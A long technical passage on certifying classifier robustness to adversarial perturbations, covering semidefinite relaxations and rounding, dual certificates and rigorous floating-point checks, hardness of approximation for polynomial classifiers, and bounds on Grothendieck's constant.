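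Together they give P(X > 0) ≥ 1/(4B). With B = 81, a draw exceeds the average with probability at least 1/324. For quadratic polynomials of Gaussians, calculating the moments directly lowers B to 15 and raises the bound to 1/60. The square of a single Gaussian attains B = 15 but exceeds its average about 32% of the time, so the bound is loose even in that case. *Bounding Probability of Small Deviation* (2010) derives tight bounds for related questions from the same two moments.

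### The size of the rounded point

Let mᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ be the fixed part of ẑᵢ and sᵢ = ‖uᵢ⊥‖ the standard deviation of its random part. Since the two parts of uᵢ are at right angles, mᵢ² + sᵢ² = ‖uᵢ‖² ≤ δ². If ξᵢ is the standard Gaussian that determines the random part, then

|ẑᵢ| ≤ |mᵢ| + sᵢ|ξᵢ| ≤ δ√(1 + ξᵢ²).

So the size of ẑ depends on the largest of n Gaussian numbers. A standard Gaussian exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most e^(−t²/2), so the probability that at least one of n does is at most n·e^(−t²/2), whether or not they are independent. This bound drops below 1 once t exceeds √(2 ln n), which is 3.65 for 784 features. For 784 independent Gaussians, the largest absolute value has a median of about 3.3 and exceeds 3.65 in fewer than one draw in five.

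The proof needs a larger constant because a single draw must both reach the average of h and stay within γδ. The argument above guarantees the first condition only with probability 1/60. A size bound that fails with probability 1/10 could fail on every draw that reaches the average, so the failure probability must be smaller than 1/60.

Awasthi and colleagues make it much smaller, at most 1/n². With the tail bound above, this takes t = √(6 ln n), or about 6.3 for 784 features. Both quantities grow very slowly with the size of the image:

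| Input | Features n | √(2 ln n) | √(6 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | 3.65 | 6.32 |
| Colour, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 4.01 | 6.94 |
| Colour, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4.88 | 8.46 |

For a particular n, a more careful calculation gives a better constant. With 784 features and t = 4.5, the chance that some Gaussian exceeds t is at most 0.0053. Subtracting this from 1/60 leaves at least 0.011, so each draw has about a 1 in 90 chance or better of reaching the average while staying within δ√(1 + 4.5²), which is about 4.6δ. The algorithm therefore solves the relaxed problem for 784 features with γ = 4.6. About 1,200 draws reduce the probability of missing an attack to one in a million. Each draw needs only a matrix multiplication, and the SDP is solved once per input and rival label.

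A certificate from a negative SDP value involves no randomness and cannot be wrong, apart from numerical error. When the value is positive, a random draw may fail to produce an attack, but the algorithm can then draw again.

### A classifier with three features

Take the score f(x) = 1.2 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ at the origin, where the label is +1. The adversary has to make

h(z) = −(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃) − 1.2

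positive. There are no squared terms, so some corner of the box attains the maximum. If all three signs agree, the quadratic part is −3δ². At the other six corners, two of the products are negative and one is positive, so the quadratic part is δ². The maximum of h is δ² − 1.2, and the exact radius is r₀ = √1.2, or about 1.095.

As for the triangle, the SDP's best solution is three vectors at angles of 120 degrees, here of length δ. Each inner product is −½δ², so the quadratic part is 1.5δ². The SDP's value is 1.5δ² − 1.2, which is negative for budgets below √0.8, or about 0.894. The SDP can certify the classifier up to that distance, and the exact radius is √1.5 (about 1.22) times as large.

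Now let δ = 1. The SDP's value is 0.3, so the algorithm starts drawing, although no attack exists within the budget. The polynomial has no linear part, so u₀ can be perpendicular to the plane of the three vectors, which makes each ẑᵢ entirely random. In that plane, the vectors can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). A draw ζ = (1.2, 0.7) then gives ẑ ≈ (1.200, 0.006, −1.206). The quadratic part is 1.45 and h is 0.25, so the label flips at ℓ∞ distance 1.206. A draw of (0.5, 0.6) gives a quadratic part of 0.46, and the label stays the same.

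In this example, the three coordinates of ẑ always sum to zero, so the quadratic part is half the sum of their squares, which equals ¾‖ζ‖². For two independent standard Gaussians, ‖ζ‖² exceeds a number s with probability e^(−s/2). The label flips when ¾‖ζ‖² is greater than 1.2, or equivalently when ‖ζ‖² is greater than 1.6, which happens with probability e^(−0.8), or about 0.45. The probability that ten draws all fail is 0.26%. A draw reaches the SDP's value of 0.3 with probability e^(−1), or about 0.37, which is far higher than the guaranteed 1 in 60.

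These figures count attacks of any size. With γ = 2, the algorithm would discard points that change a feature by more than 2. At least 31% of all draws still flip the label and respect this limit. At other budgets the SDP's value and the probabilities change as follows:

| Budget δ | SDP's value | Does an attack exist within δ? | Answer | Probability that one draw flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
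| 0.85 | −0.12 | No | Certificate | No draw needed |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | No | Attack beyond δ | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | No | Attack beyond δ | 0.45 |
| 1.20 | 0.96 | Yes | Attack | 0.57 |

In this example, even an unsuccessful draw ẑ can be stretched until it flips the label, because h has no linear part and its quadratic part is positive for every nonzero ζ. Scaling each draw until h reaches zero gives a distance between 1.095 and 1.265, depending on the direction of ζ, and any slightly larger perturbation in the same direction is an attack. When h has a linear part, stretching can lower h, as it did for 4z − 4z².

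### Degree three and above

The proof uses only the averages of single coordinates and of products of two coordinates. The SDP involves only inner products of pairs of vectors, so it has no counterpart for a cubic term zᵢzⱼzₖ. The Gaussian rounding doesn't supply one either, because when the vectors are perpendicular to u₀, the average of ẑᵢẑⱼẑₖ is zero whatever the cubic's coefficients. Larger SDPs contain variables for triple products, but turning their solutions into perturbations is much harder.

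In 2019, Awasthi and colleagues left open the case of polynomial classifiers of degree higher than two, because the known algorithms for maximizing such polynomials worked only for homogeneous ones, whose terms all have the same degree. Attacks require maximizing non-homogeneous polynomials because, as with quadratics, moving the origin to the input x adds terms of lower degree.

The approximation factor is already far larger for homogeneous cubics than for quadratics. In *Linear equations modulo 2 and the L1 diameter of convex bodies*, Khot and Naor study cubics in which every term multiplies three different variables. They observe that the semidefinite approach for quadratics doesn't carry over directly, and use convex geometry to estimate the maximum over the ±1 points within a factor of O(√(n/log n)). Hsieh and colleagues reach the same factor by rounding an SDP, so their method also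 proves an upper bound on the maximum. Their method is deterministic and returns an actual point.

Scaling z by t multiplies a homogeneous cubic by t³, so an approximation factor of K for its value corresponds to a budget factor of K^(1/3). The result of Hsieh and colleagues therefore solves the relaxed problem for these cubics with γ = O((n/log n)^(1/6)), provided that the only other term of h is the constant. For a parameter k, running time 2^(O(k)) times a polynomial in n improves the approximation factor to O(√(n/k)), which gives a budget factor of O((n/k)^(1/6)).

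A budget factor of order √(log n), or of any fixed power of log n, is unlikely to be possible even for this restricted class. Khot and Naor show that no algorithm running in quasi-polynomial time, 2^((log n)^O(1)), approximates the maximum within 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0, unless every problem in NP can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. The corresponding budget factor is the cube root of this, which still eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n. There is also an unconditional obstacle for SDPs of the usual kind. Hsieh and colleagues recall that on random cubics the SDP's value exceeds the true maximum by a factor of n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which corresponds to a gap of about n^(1/12) in the budget.

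Their method extends to homogeneous polynomials of every odd degree d. It runs in polynomial time and achieves an approximation factor of O(n^(d/2−1)), which gives a budget factor of O(n^(1/2−1/d)). For perturbations on the ℓ2 sphere, *Hardness and Approximation Results for $L_p$-Ball Constrained Homogeneous Polynomial Optimization Problems* (2012) reports an earlier deterministic algorithm with a slightly better approximation factor of O((n/log n)^(d/2−1)).

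Decoupling replaces the d copies of z in each term with d separate vectors. For odd degrees, this changes the maximum by at most a constant factor that depends on d, but for even degrees the factor can grow with n. Hsieh and colleagues give a quadratic example whose maximum rises from n to n² − n. The quadratic part of the classifier above is this example with three variables, multiplied by ½, and decoupling raises its maximum over the ±1 points from 1 to 3. This problem with even degrees does not arise when maximizing the absolute value, but an attacker needs a particular sign.

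Lower-degree terms are a separate obstacle. Hsieh and colleagues met them when applying their method to 3SAT, where the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible and each clause joins three conditions with "or". A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and the advantage over this fraction is a cubic polynomial with linear and quadratic terms. They could control those terms only by assuming that some assignment satisfies every clause. Even then, they guarantee an advantage of order n^(−3/4), up to logarithmic factors, compared with the n^(−1/2) they hoped to match from the homogeneous case. No such assumption is available for an arbitrary cubic classifier, and neither their result nor Khot and Naor's gives a budget factor for one.

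From degree four on, no budget factor makes the general problem tractable unless P = NP. This follows from a small change to the maximum-cut classifier. For a graph with n ≥ 2 points, let the score be

g(z) = c − cut(z) + n³ Σ(zᵢ² − 1)²,

with c = k − ½, a budget of 1 and the origin as the input. The last term is zero when every zᵢ is +1 or −1 and grows quickly elsewhere. If the graph has a cut of at least k edges, the corresponding corner of the box gives a score of at most −½, which is an adversarial example within the budget.

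If every cut has at most k − 1 edges, no adversarial example exists at any distance. Let sᵢ be the sign of zᵢ and let eᵢ = zᵢ − sᵢ. Moving from the corner s to z raises cut(z) by at most Σ(n|eᵢ| + neᵢ²/2), while the last term adds at least n³Σeᵢ² to the score. The adversary's net gain is always below ½, so the score stays positive. For any γ, an algorithm for the relaxed problem would therefore have to find an attack in the first case and issue a certificate in the second, which would solve maximum cut. The construction doesn't work for cubics, because a polynomial of degree 3 takes arbitrarily large values of either sign, so an attack always exists if large enough perturbations are allowed.

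Methods without a budget factor cover higher degrees but take more computing time. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) compute the exact ℓ2 radius of classifiers whose scores are polynomials of any degree. At the nearest point of the boundary between two labels, the line to the input is perpendicular to the boundary. This condition and the equation of the boundary form a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Their algorithm starts from a simpler system with known solutions and tracks every solution as it gradually deforms that system into this one. The distance from the input to the nearest real solution is the radius.

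The number of solutions to follow limits this approach. For a score of degree d in n features, a standard upper bound on that number is d^(n+1), which is 177,147 for a cubic with ten features. The true number can be much smaller, and Alexandr and colleagues derive formulas for it in several kinds of network. Their method also applies only to ℓ2 budgets, so it doesn't replace the SDP for the box.

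Sum-of-squares hierarchies provide a sequence of increasingly large SDPs whose bounds approach the true maximum of a polynomial of any degree over a box. The level r limits the degree of the polynomials used to prove each bound. *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* (2026) proves that, for a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the approximation error shrinks roughly as 1/r² once r/log₂ r exceeds a constant times n²d². The proof shows that this constant is at most 540. With that value, the guarantee for a cubic in two variables begins at a level of about 360,000, far beyond what any solver can handle. In practice low levels are often accurate, but no theorem guarantees this for every polynomial. *Revisiting the convergence rate of the Lasserre hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (2025) cites a result by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway that, unless P = NP, no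 polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the minimum of every polynomial over the box to within a fixed fraction, below 1, of the difference between its maximum and minimum.

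## What a certificate guarantees and what it leaves open

A certificate at budget δ gives the same guarantee as an exact verifier would for that distance, whatever the budget factor γ. The factor only limits how conservative the algorithm can be, because the algorithm must certify every input whose label stays the same everywhere within γδ.

A method is sound if all its certificates are true, and conservative if it leaves some robust inputs uncertified. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) compares two sound methods on an MNIST digit classifier, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel. The network still labelled 95.2% of 500 test images correctly under a gradient-based attack. A semidefinite bound certified 87.8% of the images, and a linear-programming bound certified 0.4%. The true robust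 accuracy on these images is therefore between 87.8% and 95.2%, but with the linear-programming bound alone, the range would be 0.4% to 95.2%.

The semidefinite bound can be conservative too. On a larger network for small colour photographs, 64.0% of the images withstood the attack but the bound certified only 32.8%, so it remained unknown whether almost a third of the images were robust. Awasthi and colleagues point out that earlier certificates from convex relaxations guaranteed no limit on how far the certified distance could fall short of r₀.

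For quadratic classifiers, the rounding argument of the previous section gives such a guarantee. With 784 features, whenever the SDP's value is positive, a random draw has some chance of being an attack within 4.6δ, so an attack must exist there. So if no attack exists within 4.6δ, the SDP's value cannot be positive. The largest distance the SDP certifies is therefore at least r₀/4.6 for every input and every quadratic classifier of this size, and no random vector has to be drawn for this to hold.

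The relaxation can also be exact. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) calls it exact when the SDP gives both a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation and a perturbation that attains that bound. In the algorithm for quadratic classifiers, this happens if all the vectors lie along u₀ at the budget where the SDP's value reaches zero. The rounding is then deterministic and returns a point in the box where h is zero.

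### The dual certificate

A negative maximum reported by a solver is not a proof, since the solver may have missed a higher value. The dual of the SDP provides the proof, in the form of numbers that anyone can check without a solver.

Let v be the vector (1, z₁, …, zₙ), and let M be the symmetric matrix with c in its top left corner, b/2 along the rest of the first row and column, and A in the remaining block. Then h(z) = vᵀMv. Suppose that someone provides a number μ and nonnegative numbers λ₁, …, λₙ for which the matrix

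S = diag(μ, λ₁, …, λₙ) − M

is positive semidefinite. By definition, vᵀSv is then at least zero for every v, which gives

h(z) ≤ μ + λ₁z₁² + … + λₙzₙ².

Inside the box, each zᵢ² is at most δ². Since no λᵢ is negative, it follows that

h(z) ≤ μ + δ²(λ₁ + … + λₙ).

If the right-hand side is negative, no change in the box flips the label.

In the three-feature example, h(z) = −(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃) − 1.2. Take μ = −1.2 and every λᵢ = ½. The first row and column of S are then zero, and all nine remaining entries are ½. So vᵀSv = ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)², which is never negative, and the certificate amounts to the identity

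h(z) = −1.2 + ½(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) − ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)².

Dropping the last term can only raise the right-hand side, so h(z) is at most −1.2 + 1.5δ². This bound equals the SDP's value from the previous section and is negative for budgets below 0.894.

The SDP and its dual have equal optimal values because both have strictly feasible solutions. A dual certificate therefore exists whenever the SDP's value is negative. The numbers in the certificate don't have to be optimal, because every valid choice gives an upper bound, as Raghunathan and colleagues also stress. Dathathri and colleagues use this to stop their solver as soon as the bound is good enough.

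For 784 features, the certificate consists of 785 numbers. Checking it takes one factorization of a matrix with 785 rows, which requires about 160 million arithmetic operations.

### Bad luck can hide an attack but cannot fake a certificate

An implementation can confine the algorithm's random failures to the search for an attack by issuing a certificate only after checking a dual certificate, and reporting an attack only after running the classifier on the altered input and getting a different label.

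Following the general reduction literally would be less safe. It issues a certificate whenever the optimizer's point leaves the label unchanged, which is correct if the optimizer never fails. With random rounding, every draw can miss an existing attack, and the certificate would then be false. In the three-feature example with δ = 1.2, an attack exists within the budget and each draw flips the label with probability 0.57, so ten draws all fail in about one run in 5,000.

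Some other certificates depend on chance. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and estimates how often the classifier gives each label. The certified distance is calculated from confidence bounds on these frequencies, so an unlucky sample can make the certificate false.

### From a solver's output to a rigorous bound

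SDP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and stop when their constraints hold to within a small tolerance. Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026) warn in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* that the objective value a solver reports may not be a valid bound. Here, the computed λᵢ may be slightly negative, or S may have a slightly negative eigenvalue.

Both defects are easy to repair. Replacing a negative λᵢ with zero only increases a diagonal entry of S, which cannot lower any eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is then at least −ε, adding ε to μ and to every λᵢ makes S positive semidefinite. The bound on h rises by

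ε(1 + nδ²).

With 784 features, a budget of 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the repair adds about 0.000009 to the solver's bound. A bound of −0.01 would stay negative, but a bound of −0.000001 would become positive.

*Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (Jansson, 2007) proves a general version for SDPs whose solutions have a known size limit. The method corrects the approximate dual value by the negative eigenvalues times that limit. It makes no assumption about the solver's accuracy, and a poor solution only weakens the bound. *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming* (Jansson, Chaykin and Keil) reports that this postprocessing often takes little computation compared with solving the SDP.

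The repair needs a reliable value of ε. During optimization, Dathathri and colleagues estimate the smallest eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, which takes 0.2 seconds per iteration on a large network. The estimate can exceed the true smallest eigenvalue, which would make the repair too small. They therefore compute their final bounds with a full eigendecomposition, which takes five minutes. This avoids the Lanczos method's iterative error but still involves rounding.

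A test in Rump (2006), *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, also accounts for rounding. It uses the Cholesky decomposition, which writes a matrix as RᵀR with R triangular and fails if it requires the square root of a negative number. The test subtracts a small amount from each diagonal entry and runs an ordinary floating-point Cholesky decomposition on the result. If the decomposition finishes, the original matrix is positive definite. For 785 rows in double precision, the amount given by Rump's simplest formula is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the sum of the diagonal entries. The test also works for a matrix whose entries are known only up to an error, so it can allow for rounding in the computation of M.

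The test cannot confirm that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues if one eigenvalue is exactly zero, since an arbitrarily small change could make that eigenvalue negative. Optimal dual solutions always produce such a matrix, so a usable certificate has a slightly looser bound than the optimal one. In the three-feature example, raising μ to −1.19 and each λᵢ to 0.51 makes the smallest eigenvalue of S equal to 0.01. The bound becomes −1.19 + 1.53δ², which is negative for budgets below 0.882 instead of 0.894.

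Exact arithmetic is another way to check that a matrix A is positive definite. *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) uses floating-point Cholesky only to propose a triangular integer matrix B. Exact integer arithmetic then checks that B has no zero diagonal entries and that each diagonal entry of BABᵀ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Together, these conditions imply that A is positive definite. A badly chosen B fails the check, so floating-point errors cannot lead to a false proof.

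Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, can carry out both kinds of test. According to *Lean-PEP* (2026), the software ValidSDP runs a floating-point Cholesky test with proven error bounds in the proof assistant Coq, while Lean-PEP checks exact identities between fractions.

Checking each of the solver's outputs is enough to certify a classifier, even if the solver's code contains bugs. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) verifies the code instead. It presents an SDP solver with a computer-checked proof that the solver returns a solution with small residuals whenever it meets its stopping criterion. The proof treats floating-point operations as exact, and a dual solution with small residuals can still be slightly invalid.

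Rounding errors also occur when the deployed classifier computes its score, and they can invalidate a verifier's guarantee (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020). If the computed score is never wrong by more than τ, requiring the bound on h to be below −τ removes the problem.

### What an attack in the gap zone proves

An attack at a distance d between δ and γδ proves that r₀ is at most d, but it doesn't prove that an attack exists within δ. The SDP's failure to certify δ doesn't prove that either, because the relaxation may be too loose.

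Moving the attack towards the input may settle the matter. For a number t between 0 and 1,

h(tẑ) = (ẑᵀAẑ)t² + (bᵀẑ)t + c.

This quadratic in t is negative at t = 0, unless the score at x is zero, and positive at t = 1, so it crosses zero only once between them. The quadratic formula gives the crossing t*. Any t slightly above t* gives an attack at a distance just over t*d, which is within the original budget if t*d is less than δ.

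In the three-feature example with δ = 1.2, the draw ζ = (1.2, 0.7) gives ẑ ≈ (1.440, 0.007, −1.447), which exceeds the budget. Shrinking the attack to the crossing at t* = 0.759 reduces its largest feature change to about 1.10, which is within the budget. With δ = 1, the same draw also shrinks to about 1.10, but this exceeds the budget. No search could find an attack smaller than the exact radius of 1.095, but the algorithm doesn't establish this.

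If shrinking the perturbation isn't enough, an attacker can clip each coordinate to [−δ, δ] and run a local search from there. Any attack within δ is valid, however the attacker finds it. If every attempt fails, deciding the case requires a tighter relaxation or an exact verifier.

Gap-zone attacks also affect summaries of a whole test set. Suppose the classifier labels 100 images correctly. The algorithm certifies 60 of them at δ, finds attacks within δ for 25, and finds only gap-zone attacks for the other 15. Then between 60% and 75% of the images are robust at δ. Counting the 15 as failures would give 60%, which may be too low. At distance γδ, however, all 40 uncertified images are vulnerable.

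Running the algorithm with the smaller budget δ/γ avoids gap-zone attacks, but certifying robustness at δ then requires solving a second SDP with the full budget.

### What a norm certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs the same label for every input. Such a classifier is certified at every input but is useless. They also point out that an input can receive a certificate even after an attacker has altered it.

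The three-feature classifier, for example, assigns +1 to the origin and −1 to (1.3, 0, −1.3), so the second point is an attack on the first at distance 1.3. No change of up to 0.2 per feature restores the label +1 there, and the SDP can prove this with values such as μ = −0.2339 and λ = (2.8, 0.22, 2.8). Someone who received only the altered input would see a valid certificate for the wrong label. A certificate protects against an attacker who stays within δ of an input that the classifier labels correctly.

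Cullen and colleagues add that published certificates can help an attacker, because they show which regions contain no adversarial examples and can be skipped in the search. They recommend sharing certificates only with people who already have trusted access to the model.

The matrix M depends on the input, so each new input needs its own certificate, though close neighbours of a certified input automatically get a weaker one. If x has a certificate at 0.1, an input at distance 0.03 from x has one at 0.07, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. A global guarantee would require that no two inputs within some fixed distance of each other get different labels. A classifier that always chooses a label, and uses two labels on a connected set of inputs, cannot satisfy this because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Cullen and colleagues describe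 global methods that avoid this problem by letting the classifier abstain near the boundary.

A certificate in one norm implies only limited certificates in others. An ℓ∞ certificate at 0.1 covers every change of ℓ2 norm up to 0.1, because no single feature can then change by more than 0.1. It also covers much larger ℓ2 changes if they are spread evenly over many pixels, but it doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white. The dual certificate covers somewhat more than the box, because its first inequality rules out attacks wherever λ₁z₁² + … + λₙzₙ² is less than −μ. In the three-feature example at the origin, this region is an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.55.

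Certificates for a sample of inputs don't directly give the average over a population. If the 500 digits in the experiment of Dathathri and colleagues were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would turn the certified 87.8% into a lower bound of 82.3% for the population, with 95% confidence. The sample must have played no part in choosing the classifier. The bound also applies only to the population the sample came from, so digits from a different group of writers would need a new test.

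Some changes that people barely notice are large in every one of these norms. Moving a thin white line on a black background sideways by one pixel flips some pixels between black and white, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, although the picture looks almost the same. Rotations cause the same difficulty.

A certificate can cover such changes by applying a norm to something other than pixels. Dathathri and colleagues cite work that models changes in lighting or skin tone as small changes to a generative model's latent vector, the list of numbers from which the model produces an image. A certificate for a box in the space of these vectors covers every image the model generates from that box. Those images may not include the lighting changes a camera would record if the model has learned them poorly.

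## How small the factor can be: logarithmic, constant or neither

The budget factor of order √(log n) for quadratic classifiers comes from one algorithm, so another algorithm might achieve a smaller factor. Whether one can depends on Quadratic Programming, the problem of maximizing a sum p(z) of terms aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ with i ≠ j, where each zᵢ must be +1 or −1.

### Quadratic classifiers in general

For classifiers with score c − p(z) at the origin, a budget factor of γ would give an approximation factor of γ² for Quadratic Programming, by the scaling argument for homogeneous forms. So if no fast algorithm approximates Quadratic Programming within a factor K, none can achieve a budget factor below √K.

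The best known algorithms approximate Quadratic Programming within a factor of O(log n). In *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs*, Arora, Berger and colleagues credit this result to Nesterov and to Nemirovski and his coauthors, and add that Charikar and Wirth rediscovered it in 2004 while studying clustering. Charikar and Wirth also pointed out that achieving a factor below 13/11 is NP-hard, because maximum cut is a special case. This rules out budget factors below 1.087, which is far from the √(log n) that the algorithms achieve.

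Arora and colleagues narrowed the gap in 2005. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor unless P = NP. They also proved that, for some fixed c > 0, none achieves a factor below order (log n)^c unless every problem in NP can be solved in time n^(log³ n). The second result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Refuting the exponential time hypothesis would not by itself contradict that assumption, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be much slower than n^(log³ n).

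Their proof starts from a labelling problem. Each point of a graph needs one of R labels, and each edge accepts only certain pairs of labels. It is hard to distinguish graphs in which some labelling satisfies every edge from graphs in which no labelling satisfies more than a small fraction of them, about 1 over a fixed power of R. The reduction creates 2ᴿ variables for each point, one for every string of R signs, so a ±1 assignment to these variables is a function on such strings. Label k corresponds to the function that returns the k-th sign. Large negative coefficients penalize functions that are far from linear, and the other terms reward pairs of functions whose labels satisfy an edge. The best value then differs between the two kinds of graph by a factor that is a power of R. R is roughly the logarithm of the total number of variables n, so the gap is a power of log n.

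*Near Optimal Alphabet-Soundness Tradeoff PCPs* (Minzer and Zheng, 2024) raised the exponent almost to 1 by showing that approximating Quadratic Programming within a factor of (log n)^(1−o(1)) is NP-hard under quasi-polynomial-time reductions. For the relaxed problem, the best possible budget factor for general quadratic classifiers therefore lies between (log n)^(1/2−o(1)) and O(√(log n)), unless NP has quasi-polynomial-time algorithms.

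The semidefinite program itself has a limit that doesn't depend on any such assumption. Its integrality gap, the largest possible ratio between the SDP's value and the true maximum, is of order log n for Quadratic Programming. Noga Alon and three coauthors first proved that cases with this ratio exist, without constructing one. Arora and colleagues constructed an explicit case with a ratio of order log n / log log n, and *SDP Gaps and UGC-Hardness for Max-Cut-Gain* gives a simpler one with the full log n. If p is a case with a ratio of order log n, the SDP certifies the classifier c − p(z) only up to a distance of order r₀/√(log n). Better rounding can't change this, because the certificate doesn't use the rounding.

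For real inputs, the difference between a logarithmic and a constant factor is small, because √(log n) grows slowly. The lower bounds hold only as n grows without limit, so they don't rule out that a factor of 2 is enough for every image size in current use.

### Why some quadratics allow a constant

The Goemans–Williamson rounding, which turns each of the SDP's unit vectors into a random sign, shows which quadratics are easier. If two vectors have inner product t, the product of their signs is on average

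(2/π) arcsin t = (2/π)(t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …).

The SDP's objective uses t itself, so the linear term of the series recovers 2/π, or about 64%, of the SDP's value. The outcome then depends on how much the higher powers add or subtract.

If two unit vectors have inner product t, then their k-th tensor powers have inner product tᵏ. The k-th tensor power of a unit vector is also a unit vector, and its entries are all the products of k entries of the original. Replacing t by tᵏ therefore gives another candidate solution of the same SDP.

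If the matrix of coefficients A is positive semidefinite, every such solution has a value of at least zero. The higher powers therefore cannot lower the average value, and the signs achieve on average at least 2/π of the SDP's value. The objective factor is π/2, so the budget factor for a score c − zᵀAz at the origin is √(π/2), or about 1.25. The bound of π/2 goes back to Alexander Grothendieck, and Nesterov used it to analyse the algorithm in 1998. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) reports that Briët, Regev and Saket later proved that improving on this factor is NP-hard. Maximum cut also belongs to this class, but its budget factor is only 1.067 because its matrices have extra structure.

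Each term of a bilinear form multiplies a variable from one group by a variable from a second group. For example, an image classifier's score is bilinear if each term multiplies two pixels that share a side. Labelling the pixels black and white like the squares of a chessboard gives the two groups, because pixels that share a side always get different labels.

Here the higher powers can hurt, but only by a limited amount. Let V be the SDP's value. Reversing all the vectors of one group reverses the sign of the objective, so no solution has a value below −V. The coefficients of the series sum to 1, of which the linear term accounts for 2/π. In the worst case, the signs therefore achieve

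(2/π)V − (1 − 2/π)V = (4/π − 1)V ≈ 0.27V.

So the SDP's value is at most 3.66 times the true maximum, whatever the size of the matrix. This is a weak form of Grothendieck's inequality, which states that for some constant K, every real matrix (aᵢⱼ) and all unit vectors uᵢ and vⱼ,

Σ aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ ≤ K · max Σ aᵢⱼεᵢηⱼ,

where the maximum is over all choices of signs εᵢ and ηⱼ. The smallest K that works is Grothendieck's constant, K_G.

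Jean-Louis Krivine lowered the bound to 1.7822 by changing the vectors before rounding. This turns each inner product t into sin(ct), where c = ln(1 + √2), so the arcsine returns ct without any higher powers. Krivine could put the minus signs in the sine series into the vectors of just one group. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* that Krivine believed this value was optimal, and that Braverman and his coauthors disproved this in 2011. With the help of an AI research system, Saha and colleagues placed K_G between 1.7135 and 1.7818.

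By October 2026 the known range for K_G was much narrower. *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) proves that K_G lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026) gives a computer-assisted proof that it is below 1.77987164. The corresponding budget factor, √K_G, is between 1.331 and 1.335, so more digits of K_G would make no practical difference to an attacker.

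No polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a smaller factor for bilinear forms unless P = NP. *Towards computing the Grothendieck constant* (Raghavendra and Steurer, 2009) derived this from the unique games conjecture, which is now a theorem.

The argument fails for general quadratic forms because the same vectors appear on both sides of every product. Flipping the sign of every vector leaves the objective unchanged, so its minimum can be much further from zero than its maximum. For n features with n even, the form −Σzᵢzⱼ, summed over all pairs, has a maximum of n/2 over the ±1 points and a minimum of −n(n − 1)/2. Bounding the higher powers below by this minimum therefore gives no useful guarantee.

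Some cases lie between bilinear and general. Consider the graph with one point per feature and an edge wherever aᵢⱼ is not zero. Its chromatic number χ is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no edge joins two of the same colour. *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2020) cites the known result that the integrality gap is O(log χ), so a constant factor is possible whenever χ is bounded. If the image classifier's score also multiplies diagonal neighbours, four colours are enough for an image of any size.

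| Quadratic part of the score | Ratio of the SDP's value to the true maximum | Budget factor without linear terms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cut | at most 1.138 | 1.067 |
| Positive semidefinite | at most π/2 ≈ 1.571 | 1.253 |
| Bilinear | at most K_G ≈ 1.78 | 1.33 |
| Products along a graph with chromatic number χ | O(log χ) | O(√(log χ)) |
| Any, without squared terms | O(log n) | O(√(log n)) |

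### What a linear term changes

All these budget factors rely on the scaling argument, which fails when the polynomial has a linear part, even if it has no squared terms. For example, z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ has a maximum of 1 over the box, reached at the corner (1, 1), but doubling that point to (2, 2) lowers the value to 0.

For bilinear forms, a constant factor survives if the algorithm treats the two parts separately. Let Q be the largest value of the quadratic part in the box and L the largest value of the linear part, so that no change within the budget achieves more than Q + L. The algorithm tries two kinds of change, both with γ = 2.7:

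- It rounds the SDP for the quadratic part alone. Reversing all the signs leaves the quadratic part unchanged and reverses the linear part, so the algorithm can choose the version whose linear part is not negative. Stretching by 2.7 gives at least 2.7²·Q/1.78, or about 4.09Q.
- It applies the sign rule to one group of variables and leaves the other group at zero. No products remain, and the better of the two groups gives at least 2.7·L/2 = 1.35L.

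If Q is at least a quarter of Q + L, the rounded point is good enough, since 4.09/4 exceeds 1. Otherwise L is more than three quarters of the sum, and 1.35 × 0.75 also exceeds 1. The small excess over 1 allows for the randomness of the rounding. The classifier that multiplies adjacent pixels therefore has a budget factor of 2.7 at every input and for every image size. The general algorithm's guaranteed factor is 4.6 at 784 features and grows with n.

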